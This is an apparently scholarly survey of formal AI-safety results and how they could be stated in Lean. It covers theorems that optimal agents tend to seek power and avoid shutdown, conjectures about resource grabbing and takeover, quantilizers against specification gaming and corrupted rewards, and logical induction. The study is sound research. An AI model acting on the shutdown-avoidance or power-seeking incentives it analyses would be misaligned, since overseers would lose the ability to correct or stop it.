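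The result about shutdown is a corollary of Theorem 6.13. If an agent can stay forever in any of several states, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Shutdown is usually a single terminal state, so agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run behaviours available. But the corollary applies to any state where an agent can stay forever, so it also implies that a robot tends not to stand forever in the exact centre of a room.

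### Delays and the discount rate

The propositions that cover every γ need the two routes to match step by step, and real environments rarely have such exact symmetry. Suppose that shutdown is now one step from the fork, while the route to the workshop and library passes through two corridor states. Every state has reward 1 except for one, which has reward 0. There are six places for the zero:

- If it is in either corridor state, shutdown is strictly better.
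- If it is at shutdown, the other route is strictly better.
- If it is at the fork, the workshop or the library, the two routes are equally good.

So for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, two arrangements favour shutdown and only one favours the alternative. Under average reward the corridor no longer matters, and the only strict preference is against shutdown, as the corollary requires. Turner and colleagues left the connection between average reward and discount rates just below 1 to future work. This example shows that the shutdown result doesn't carry over to those rates in its present form. In this environment, it does carry over if the final places all have different rewards and γ is close enough to 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that the shutdown result rests on a corollary without discounting, but omits the corollary to keep the mathematics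 simple.

Seeking POWER can also be a mistake. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. These numbers arise in the following layout. A robot can go straight to a hall, then enter either of two rooms and stay there. Or it can first go to a lounge, where it can stay forever or move on to the hall. The robot can settle in any of three places from the lounge but only two from the hall, so going to the lounge seeks more POWER. But if the lounge isn't the best of the three places, stopping there only delays the better reward.

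The counterexample takes the limit of optimal behaviour as γ approaches 1. Under average reward, a delay does not lower the average, so going to the lounge is always optimal. Papers often write "γ = 1" for both the limit and average reward, and a formal version would have to distinguish them.

### What a Lean version needs

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of any of these theorems. Most of the definitions would be short. For single reward functions, a few lines of Lean express ≥most:

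```lean
def AtLeastAsOften {S : Type*} [Finite S]
    (f g : (S → ℝ) → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ R : S → ℝ,
    {R' : S → ℝ | (∃ φ : Equiv.Perm S, R' = R ∘ φ) ∧ f R' < g R'}.ncard ≤
    {R' : S → ℝ | (∃ φ : Equiv.Perm S, R' = R ∘ φ) ∧ g R' < f R'}.ncard
```

`S` is the set of states, `R` is a reward function, `φ` is a permutation, and `R ∘ φ` is the permuted reward function. `ncard` counts the members of a set. To compare two directions, `f` could be 1 when right is optimal and 0 otherwise, and `g` could be 1 when left is optimal and 0 otherwise.

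The inequality in this relation must be non-strict (`≤`). Thorstad prints a strict inequality in the formula, but correctly writes "at least as many" in the next sentence. With a strict inequality the theorems would all be false, because a constant reward function makes every comparison a tie, so both counts are 0.

For a fixed γ below 1, the rest is also fairly easy to formalize. Lean already has finite MDPs. Distributions over reward functions are ordinary probability measures on lists of real numbers, and Mathlib can permute the entries of these lists. The optimal value is the largest of finitely many weighted sums of rewards, so its expectation exists whenever the rewards are bounded. The proofs need little more than the exchange of rewards described above.

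The limits are harder to formalize. The set of optimal policies has a limit as γ approaches 1 only if it eventually stops changing, and someone would have to prove in Lean that it does. The set stops changing because each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ.

Theorem 6.13 depends on the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. The library *RL Theory in Lean* already contains a proof that a finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, which it constructs by averaging over time. Its uniqueness theorem assumes that every state can reach every other and that the chain is aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of some period longer than one step. A robot that settles in one room violates the first assumption because it never reaches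 the others again, and a robot that alternates between two rooms violates the second. Theorem 6.13 therefore needs a more general result about long-run averages, which is standard in pen-and-paper mathematics.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely behave optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-maker has a parameter θ, such as its utility function, and chooses between outcome sets A and B with probabilities p(A | θ) and p(B | θ). In its simplest form, the decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ with this property:

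> Whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), also p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

In every orbit, at least as many parameters favour B as favour A, because φ again matches each parameter that favours A with a different one that favours B.

One example of a retargetable function has no goals. It takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. Replacing 1 with any other number changes its choice from A to B, so it is retargetable. A function that always chooses A isn't retargetable, because changing the number never changes its choice.

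The example has five possible swaps, and B wins for five of the six numbers. In general, if n permutations redirect the agent from A to B and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The earlier paper had raised the question of whether a million such permutations would imply a stronger tendency than one. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes lower bounds of this kind, under which the share of parameters that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

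A Lean proof of the simple version should be short, because it needs only permutations and a one-to-one function between finite sets. Showing that a particular training process is retargetable is harder. For example, if a robot learns by trial and error and rarely finds a distant room, moving the reward to that room may not change what the robot learns to do, and then the condition fails. To apply the theorem to a large neural network, someone would have to define the parameter and what it means to permute it, then show that training responds in the required way.

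### Random agents and sets of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a finite decision tree instead of an MDP with discounted rewards. An agent that maximizes expected utility moves through the tree until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries, one for each strategy the agent could follow from there, and more power means a larger set.

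The agent's utility function is random. Tarsney assumes only that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, that every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, and that complete indifference has probability zero. The results concern a choice between positions X and Y and use four definitions of "more power":

| X offers more power than Y if | A random agent chooses X |
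|---|---|
| X has all of Y's lotteries and others besides | More than half the time |
| Y's lotteries lie in the interior of X's set | With probability 1 |
| X has a permuted copy of Y's lotteries and others besides | At least half the time |
| A permuted copy of Y's lotteries lies in the interior of X's set | More than half the time |

The third row can be an exact tie. Suppose that Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and the other with (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is a permuted copy of Y's lottery, with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is an extra option. But the agent chooses Y if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and X if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely.

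Under Tarsney's assumptions, no definition of power can rank all positions and still predict which ones random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving each of the others at 1/5. An agent that assigns utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others gets 1/2 in the first and 3/5 in the second. The assumptions allow nearly all random agents to be of the first type, or nearly all to be of the second, so they don't determine which position most agents prefer.

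The theory predicts more when agents can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than this for an expected-utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. If even the most powerful agents can hope for much less power, as in human societies today, the results may predict little.

These theorems could also be formalized in Lean. Mathlib has the main tool in the proofs, a theorem that separates a convex set from a point outside it. But a formal version must define "interior" carefully. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so lotteries over three outcomes form a flat triangle in three-dimensional space, which has no interior there. With Mathlib's `interior` in that space, the second definition of power would never apply, and the theorem about it would be vacuously true. The interior has to be relative to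 the plane of the triangle, or its equivalent for more outcomes.

Tarsney's own proof has a slip of this kind. To show that the fourth definition doesn't guarantee the choice of X, it uses a position that offers either of two outcomes for certain. The lotteries available from that position form a line segment, which has no interior even in the right plane. The claim is still true, as a different example shows. Suppose Y gives three outcomes with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and X offers every lottery close to 10%, 30% and 60%. X has more power under the fourth definition, but an agent that likes the first outcome best and the third least chooses Y.

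### Resources and other agents

Turner and colleagues end by conjecturing that an optimal agent that discounts the future very little will usually gain power by gathering resources, and that any other agents will be worse off. This goes well beyond their theorems. The paper doesn't define resources or what makes another agent worse off, and its MDPs contain only one agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that nobody yet has a formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers others.

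Later papers sometimes drop these qualifications. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the theorem covers most reward functions but not all, yet concludes that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are now possible. The theorem is about POWER, which is the average value of an agent's best options. An agent can raise its POWER by putting itself in a better position to help people. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who would each accept anyone's suggestion. Each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's.

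An older model does include resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes 2015 work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it uses in one may yield new resources. It maximizes the sum of the regions' utilities, so it drains any region it doesn't care about if the resources are useful elsewhere. This model is much closer to the conjecture, but it assumes that the agent is indifferent to some regions. The argument was supposed to settle whether advanced AI systems would be indifferent to the region where people live.

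### Objections and replies

One of Thorstad's three objections to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk is "premise shifting". The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems that are likely to pursue something so strongly that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems show at most that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other values count against that. Defenders can reply that the theorems were only meant to support one step of the argument, and that Tarsney's result about absolute power supports a stronger one. But neither the theorems nor Tarsney's result shows that an agent's other values will fail to restrain it.

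Thorstad also questions whether the threat is durable. His Dreamland example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the robot at the fork could come to rest in any of 100 states on the left but only two on the right, going left would be optimal for about 98% of reward functions under average reward. If the theorems predict behaviour, designers can make AI systems safe by adding Dreamland. If they don't, because a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike, then counting states doesn't show that agents avoid shutdown either.

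A defender could answer that designers want useful systems and would train away any preference for Dreamland. That may be right, but the argument then relies on training instead of the count. The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, much as the coherence theorems depend on how the modeller defines an outcome.

Finally, Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any actual agent from permuting its goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had these values swapped. That doesn't mean this person nearly became a robber, and adding more possible crimes wouldn't make that more likely. Similarly, most permutations of an AI system's goals may favour avoiding shutdown even if its training was never likely to produce those goals.

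This seems to be the strongest of the three. The count becomes a probability if D treats all states alike, because the orbit then has only one member and ≥most is an ordinary inequality. Tarsney makes the corresponding assumption about outcomes. But designers choose rewards and training data for a purpose. Turner and colleagues concede this but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney argues that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be alarming, but offers no argument that the goals of real systems are close to random.

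Some researchers have tried to replace random goals with learned ones. According to *The Veto Variable*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if its goal comes from the set of goals compatible with its training. This is a better model of a trained system, but it still assumes that training produces an agent with a goal. Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad cites, makes few assumptions about designers and finds that only a handful of tendencies remain, such as preserving options and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

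The definitions have also drawn objections. The forum post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* argues that parts of the formal account don't fit the intuitive concepts. This matters because the account is meant to predict how AI systems will behave. Turner and colleagues raise one such problem themselves. POWER assumes perfect play, but a person who could pick the winning lottery ticket doesn't have the power to win the lottery if they don't know which ticket it is. Their appendix gives a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

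Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In his 2022 thesis, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023, he added a note to the top of the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that the post gives an unrealistic picture of rewards. In training, rewards adjust a network's parameters, and the resulting system need not try to maximize reward. He added that the paper on retargetability treats reward functions more realistically.

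A machine-checked proof wouldn't affect this criticism, which accepts the theorems and rejects the model of AI systems they use.

### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions with more options tend to have more POWER and be optimal, for γ below 1 | Statable now | The statements need finite MDPs, permutations and a count |
| Agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid any single terminal state | Statable now | Long-run visit shares need a limit theorem for general finite Markov chains |
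| Retargetable decision-makers favour the larger set for at least as many parameters | Statable now | The proof matches parameters one to one |
| Random agents tend to choose larger sets of lotteries | Statable now | Someone must define "interior" relative to the plane of lotteries |
| Training a neural network is a retargetable process | Informal | Nobody has agreed on the parameter or on what permuting it means |
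| Optimal policies accumulate resources at the expense of other agents | Informal | The model has no resources and only one agent |
| Advanced AI systems will seek power over people | Informal | POWER doesn't measure control over people, and the goals of real systems aren't random |

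## Quantilizers and their cost bound

An agent that always chooses the best option it can find may choose one that nobody wanted. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of actions, ranked by expected utility. A base distribution sets how much each action counts towards that percentage, for example according to how likely a person is to take it. The agent therefore favors effective actions but stays close to ordinary ones, and MIRI describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximizer.

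### The definition and the bound

Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and let q be a number above 0 and at most 1. To build a q-quantilizer, rank the actions by expected utility and go down the list from the best. Give each action the probability p(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The action that completes the total gets only the remainder, and all worse actions get 0. For q = 0.01, this might look as follows:

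| Action | Base probability | p(a)/q | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Second best | 0.7% | 70% | 50% |
| All others | 98.8% | 9,880% | 0% |

Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of action a. By construction, Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

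Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The agent doesn't need to know the cost function, so the bound also covers harms its designers never thought of.

Suppose a person would cause some disaster with probability one in a million. Setting c(a) = 1 for actions that cause it and 0 for the rest, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it with probability at most one in 10,000. The probability reaches that bound if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. If the person's probability is 1% instead, the bound is 100% and so guarantees nothing.

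Taylor also proved that no other agent with the same guarantee gets more expected utility. Suppose that, for every non-negative cost function, the expected cost under a distribution P is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution p. A cost of 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others has expected cost P(a) under P and p(a) under p, so P(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Expected utility is highest under these caps when P gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what the q-quantilizer does.

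### Ties at the threshold

The remainder is easy to get wrong. In the table, the best action has a base probability of 0.5% and the best two together have 1.2%, so no set of top actions has exactly 1%. An agent that always took the best action would take it 200 times as often as the base does, which breaks the bound. Sampling from the best two in proportion to their base probabilities would satisfy the bound, with a factor of about 83, but would give lower expected utility than the quantilizer.

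The definition in Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, has another problem when actions have equal utilities. It gives the remainder to an action whose utility equals the threshold, but doesn't specify which one. Suppose 100 actions are equally likely and equally good, and q = 0.1, so that no action may have a probability above 10%. The formula gives the action that receives the remainder a probability of 1 if it is at the top of the list and −8.9 if it is at the bottom. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli avoid this by dividing the remainder among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities.

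### A Lean statement

With finitely many actions, the bound is a statement about finite sums, and the proof above should take only a few lines of Lean. The sketch below, which has not been compiled, also covers infinitely many actions.

```lean
theorem expected_cost_le {A : Type*} [MeasurableSpace A]
    (p Q : Measure A) (q : ℝ≥0∞)
    (cap : Q ≤ q⁻¹ • p) (cost : A → ℝ≥0∞) :
    ∫⁻ a, cost a ∂Q ≤ q⁻¹ * ∫⁻ a, cost a ∂p := by
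  sorry
```

The hypothesis `cap` means that Q gives every set of actions at most 1/q times its base probability. A full development would also define the quantilizer, handling the remainder correctly, and prove that it satisfies `cap`. The type `ℝ≥0∞` contains the non-negative real numbers and infinity, and `∫⁻` is the integral for functions that take values in it.

The bound is false if it is stated with real-valued costs and Lean's ordinary integral, `∫`, although they would seem a more natural choice. According to Mathlib's documentation page *Bochner integral*, `∫` is 0 for any function that is not integrable, including any cost whose true average is infinite.

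For example, let the actions be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action n has base probability 1/2ⁿ and costs 2ⁿ. Each action adds 1 to the base distribution's expected cost, so the total is infinite, but Lean's ordinary integral gives 0. If action 1 has the highest utility and q = 1/2, the quantilizer always takes action 1, which costs 2, so the inequality becomes 2 ≤ 2 · 0, which is false.

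Stating the theorem with `∫⁻` fixes the problem, because the inequality becomes 2 ≤ ∞, which is true. The theorem can also keep `∫` and assume that the cost is integrable under the base distribution. Irving's debate proof avoids the issue by allowing only finitely many outcomes.

The kernel would not accept a proof of the false version, so an author would soon notice the problem. The convention is more dangerous inside an assumption. Suppose a theorem assumes that the base distribution is safe, in the form `∫ a, cost a ∂p ≤ 1`. A cost with an infinite average satisfies this, because the convention sets its integral to 0. The most dangerous base distributions would then meet the theorem's condition for safety.

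Neither of Taylor's theorems seems to have a published machine-checked proof, although the Manifund funding proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* lists quantilizers as a candidate for formalization.

### Hidden benefits

A utility function can leave out benefits as well as costs. Carey writes the true value of an action as U(a) + I(a), where U is the agent's utility function and I is everything U omits. The average of I under the base distribution is at least −k. If I is never positive, Taylor's bound implies that the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average U minus k/q.

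If I can be as high as c, the guarantee is weaker by a further (1 − q)c/q, which is 99c for q = 0.01. This is because the base distribution may contain large hidden harms that equally large hidden benefits cancel out, and a quantilizer can concentrate on the harmful actions and lose the beneficial ones. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If I has no limit in either direction, the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy the base distribution exactly.

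Carey also considers the case where I is at least −c but has no upper limit, and concludes that the best guarantee comes from either pure maximizing or pure copying. The conclusion is right, but the printed theorem is false. It states that for any strategy, some permitted I keeps the true value at or below both the base's average U minus k and the highest possible U minus c. Suppose there is only one action, k = 0 and c = 1. Then I can't be negative, so the true value is at least U, which is more than U − 1. The proof shows only that some permitted I keeps the true value at or below the larger of the two quantities. That is enough for the conclusion, but Lean would have rejected the step from there to the printed theorem.

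### Divergence penalties and best-of-n sampling

Training a language model on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P(a)/p(a)) over actions a drawn from the new model P, where p is the original model. A 0.01-quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as p does, so its KL divergence from p is at most ln 100, or about 4.6.

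A limit on the divergence gives a much weaker guarantee than a limit on every ratio. Suppose again that the base causes a disaster with probability one in a million. If the disastrous actions get the highest scores, a model with a divergence of 4.6 can cause a disaster about 38% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer.

A penalty does imply a cap when the scores are bounded. If the highest and lowest scores differ by w and the penalty has weight β, the optimal model takes no action more than e^(w/β) times as often as the base, so Taylor's bound holds with that factor in place of 1/q. If the scores are unbounded, this factor can be arbitrarily large.

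Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can return an answer a only if it draws a at least once, which has probability at most n · p(a). By Taylor's optimality theorem, a quantilizer with the same guarantee scores at least as high on average. The difference can be small. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of 100 samples averages 0.990, and a 0.01-quantilizer averages 0.995.

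### Repeated choices

Taylor's bound covers a single choice. Suppose an agent makes T choices in a row and quantilizes each one separately. At each step, it takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would, so it produces any particular sequence of actions at most (1/q)^T times as often. The bound on expected cost therefore rises from 1/q to (1/q)^T times the base distribution's expected cost.

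The bound can be exact. Suppose a lock has a code of three numbers from 1 to 100, opening it would be a disaster, and the base picks each number uniformly at random. The base opens the lock with probability one in a million. Each number is exactly 1% of the base distribution, so if the utility function ranks the correct number highest at each step, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it every time and opens the lock with probability 1.

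Keeping the total factor at 100 over 100 steps would require a q of about 0.955 at each step, so the agent could discard only the worst 4.5% of its options. It could instead quantilize once over complete plans, which restores the factor of 1/q, but it would then have to rank whole plans and would usually get less utility than by quantilizing each step.

The factor also stays at 1/q if the steps don't affect one another and the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each action. The cost in the lock example isn't such a sum, because no single number does any harm on its own.

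*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) studies a version for finite MDPs. Each state has an unknown penalty, and the agent chooses the policy that does best against the worst penalties for which the base policy's average penalty is at most 1. A policy's worst-case value is its average reward minus a constant times the largest ratio between how often it visits a state and how often the base policy does. The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula. With geometric discounting, an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time.

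The result depends on what counts as a state. If states record the numbers entered so far, the agent reaches the open-lock state a million times as often as the base policy does, and the formula accounts for this. If states record only the latest number, no penalty can represent the disaster.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues use quantilization against faulty reward signals in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their simple setting, an agent can stay in any state, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the observed reward is wrong in a small number of states. An agent that maximizes observed reward may settle in one of these states and get almost no true reward. The quantilizing agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

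This agent is a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over states. Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt and at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify. The best choice of δ is about 0.968, so at least 3.2% of states qualify. By Taylor's bound, the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most 0.1% divided by 3.2%, which is also about 3.2%. The agent's average reward is then within about 0.06 of the maximum.

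Everitt and colleagues also prove a bound for environments where an agent can't get a high reward by staying in one state. They assume that under every fixed policy, the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. An agent that always stays put never leaves its first state, so the simple setting violates this assumption and the general theorem, as printed, doesn't cover it. Making the assumption only about the policies the agent samples from would probably fix this.

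### From the bound to a safe agent

Designers can conclude that a quantilizer is safe only if they know the base distribution is safe enough that multiplying its risk by 1/q would be tolerable. According to the forum post *explained simply quantilizers*, the chance of an extreme action is tiny because these agents pick from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. That is true only if extreme actions are much rarer than q in the base distribution.

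Rare failures are hard to measure. If N independent demonstrations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Establishing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million demonstrations without failures. Carey's largest dataset has 3,835 demonstrations, which could establish an upper limit of about 0.08% at best. For a 0.01-quantilizer, that limit gives a bound of 8%.

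The base distribution also depends on how the designers describe the options, and no theorem determines which description to use. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. Choosing an action at random nearly always leads to the corrupt state, but choosing between the two states at random leads there only half the time.

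The bound also requires the cost to depend only on the action. An email that is harmless when one person sends it may do damage when a million copies of an AI system send it on the same day. The cost of each email then depends on what the other copies do. Treating all their emails as one joint action brings back the factor of (1/q)^T, where T is the number of copies.

Critics of such limited agents object that an agent of this kind could build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. By the bound, if a person would build one with probability one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that person's behavior does so with probability at most one in 10,000. But this again relies on a probability that nobody has measured.

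Carey tested quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simple games. In all three, an agent trained to maximize a flawed score exploited the flaw, and the quantilizers got higher true scores. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but a 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was video pinball, the only game where the theory gives a guarantee. It had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% is fewer than four demonstrations, and a network trained on so few can only roughly approximate the distribution in the theorem.

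### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's | Statable now | The proof is one line, but the integral must allow infinite costs or assume integrability |
| No agent with the same guarantee has more expected utility | Statable now | The definition must divide probability correctly at the threshold |
| Separate quantilization of T choices costs at most (1/q)^T times as much | Statable now | The proof multiplies the caps for each step |
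| Kosoy's results for finite MDPs | Statable now | Lean has finite MDPs, though proving the running time would be laborious |
| Everitt and colleagues' bounds for corrupt rewards | Statable now | The general version needs long-run visit shares and a corrected assumption |
| Quantilizing makes a powerful AI system safe | Informal | Nobody has specified a base distribution for such a system or shown that its costs are low enough |

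## Logical induction

A quantilizer ranks its actions by expected utility, which can take more computation to work out than an agent has time for. Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for this limit. It requires P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because anything implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even though 10% would be a sensible estimate for someone who hasn't computed the digit.

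In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gave a method for assigning probabilities to every sentence of a formal language and revising them day by day. They treat each probability as a price, and call the sequence of prices a logical inductor if no fast program could make unlimited money by trading at those prices.

### Prices, traders and worlds

The definition uses these parts:

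- A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same criterion, compares the process to a theorem prover for a trusted theory.
- A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of one share in the sentence φ, a rational number from 0 to 1. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.
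- A trading strategy for day n names finitely many sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy in each. A negative number means selling. The formula may use any prices up to and including day n, but it must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can't cause a sudden jump in the trade.
- A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. It is efficiently computable if a program can write down Tₙ in time polynomial in n.

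Trading rules must be continuous because some sentences refer to the market's own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader with a rule that switches abruptly at 50 cents could buy χ below that price, sell it at or above that price, and profit in every case. A continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

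A world marks every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Some plausible worlds contain mathematical falsehoods that the deductive process hasn't yet ruled out. In a world W, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if not, the trader's holdings after day n have the value

Σᵢ≤ₙ Σ_φ Tᵢ[φ] · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

where Tᵢ[φ] is the number of shares of φ bought on day i. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion says that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

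### Two contradictory sentences

Let φ be "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even", and suppose the market prices φ at 40 cents and ¬φ at 50 cents every day. Each day, a trader buys one share of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 10 cents. After n days it has gained n/10 dollars in every plausible world, so it exploits the market without using any information about π. If the prices added up to more than $1, it could sell both instead.

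If "the digit is odd" replaces ¬φ, the two sentences still contradict each other, but because of arithmetic rather than the word "not". The early plausible worlds therefore include some in which both sentences are false, and in those worlds the trader loses 90 cents a day. If the deductive process shows on day 100 that exactly one sentence is true, those worlds stop being plausible. The trader's value never falls below −$90 and grows without limit after day 100, so this trader exploits the market too.

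### Why a logical inductor exists

The existence proof begins by finding prices at which a single trader cannot profit. On any day, the trader's strategy involves a finite number k of sentences, so the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube. The proof adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from the cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one price list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it makes no profit in any world.

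For example, let x and y be the prices of φ and ¬φ, and let the trader buy 1 − x − y shares of each. The adjustment turns (x, y) into (1 − y, 1 − x), so its fixed points are the price lists with x + y = 1. Starting from (0.4, 0.5), the adjustment gives (0.5, 0.6) and then (0.4, 0.5) again, so repeating it never reaches a fixed point.

The algorithm instead tries lists of rational prices one after another until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Brouwer's theorem and continuity guarantee that the search ends. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the trader never gains more than $1 in total. In the example, the limit on day 10 is 1/1,024 of a dollar. This limit holds even in worlds where φ and ¬φ are both true or both false, so the two prices must add up to within 1/1,024 of $1.

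The next step is a procedure that caps a trader's losses at a budget of b dollars. It copies the trader's trades until one could take the losses past b in some plausible world. It scales that trade down to stay within the budget, then makes no further trades. Suppose the budget is $5, the trader has lost $3 in the worst plausible world, and its next trade could lose another $4 there. The procedure halves that trade and then stops. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so with a large enough budget the procedure never changes its trades.

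The last step combines all efficiently computable traders into one. Because no algorithm can decide which programs run in polynomial time, the proof pairs every program with every polynomial, runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows, and substitutes an empty strategy if the program doesn't produce a valid one in time. The resulting list includes every efficiently computable trader. The combined trader gives trader k with budget b the weight 1/2^(k+b). Trader k makes no trades before day k, and very large budgets don't restrict its trades, so each day's combination reduces to a finite sum.

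If any efficiently computable trader exploited the market, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains. The other traders could lose at most the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2, so the combined trader would exploit the market too. But the algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader can never gain more than $1.

### Four consequences

Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of properties from the criterion. In the four below, Γ is a consistent theory, and the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict Γ.

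For every sentence φ, the prices Pₙ(φ) converge to a limit, P_∞(φ). If they kept swinging between a low and a high value, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The trader must never hold more than one share, because otherwise it might keep buying during each dip and risk unlimited losses.

A logical inductor must do more than converge, since a market can converge by pricing every sentence at $0 until a proof appears and at $1 afterwards. If a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Γ can't prove this in general. Γ can still prove the claim for each input n, with a proof that traces the program's run on n. For large n, the market prices the claim about input n near $1 by day n, even if running the program on n would take millions of days.

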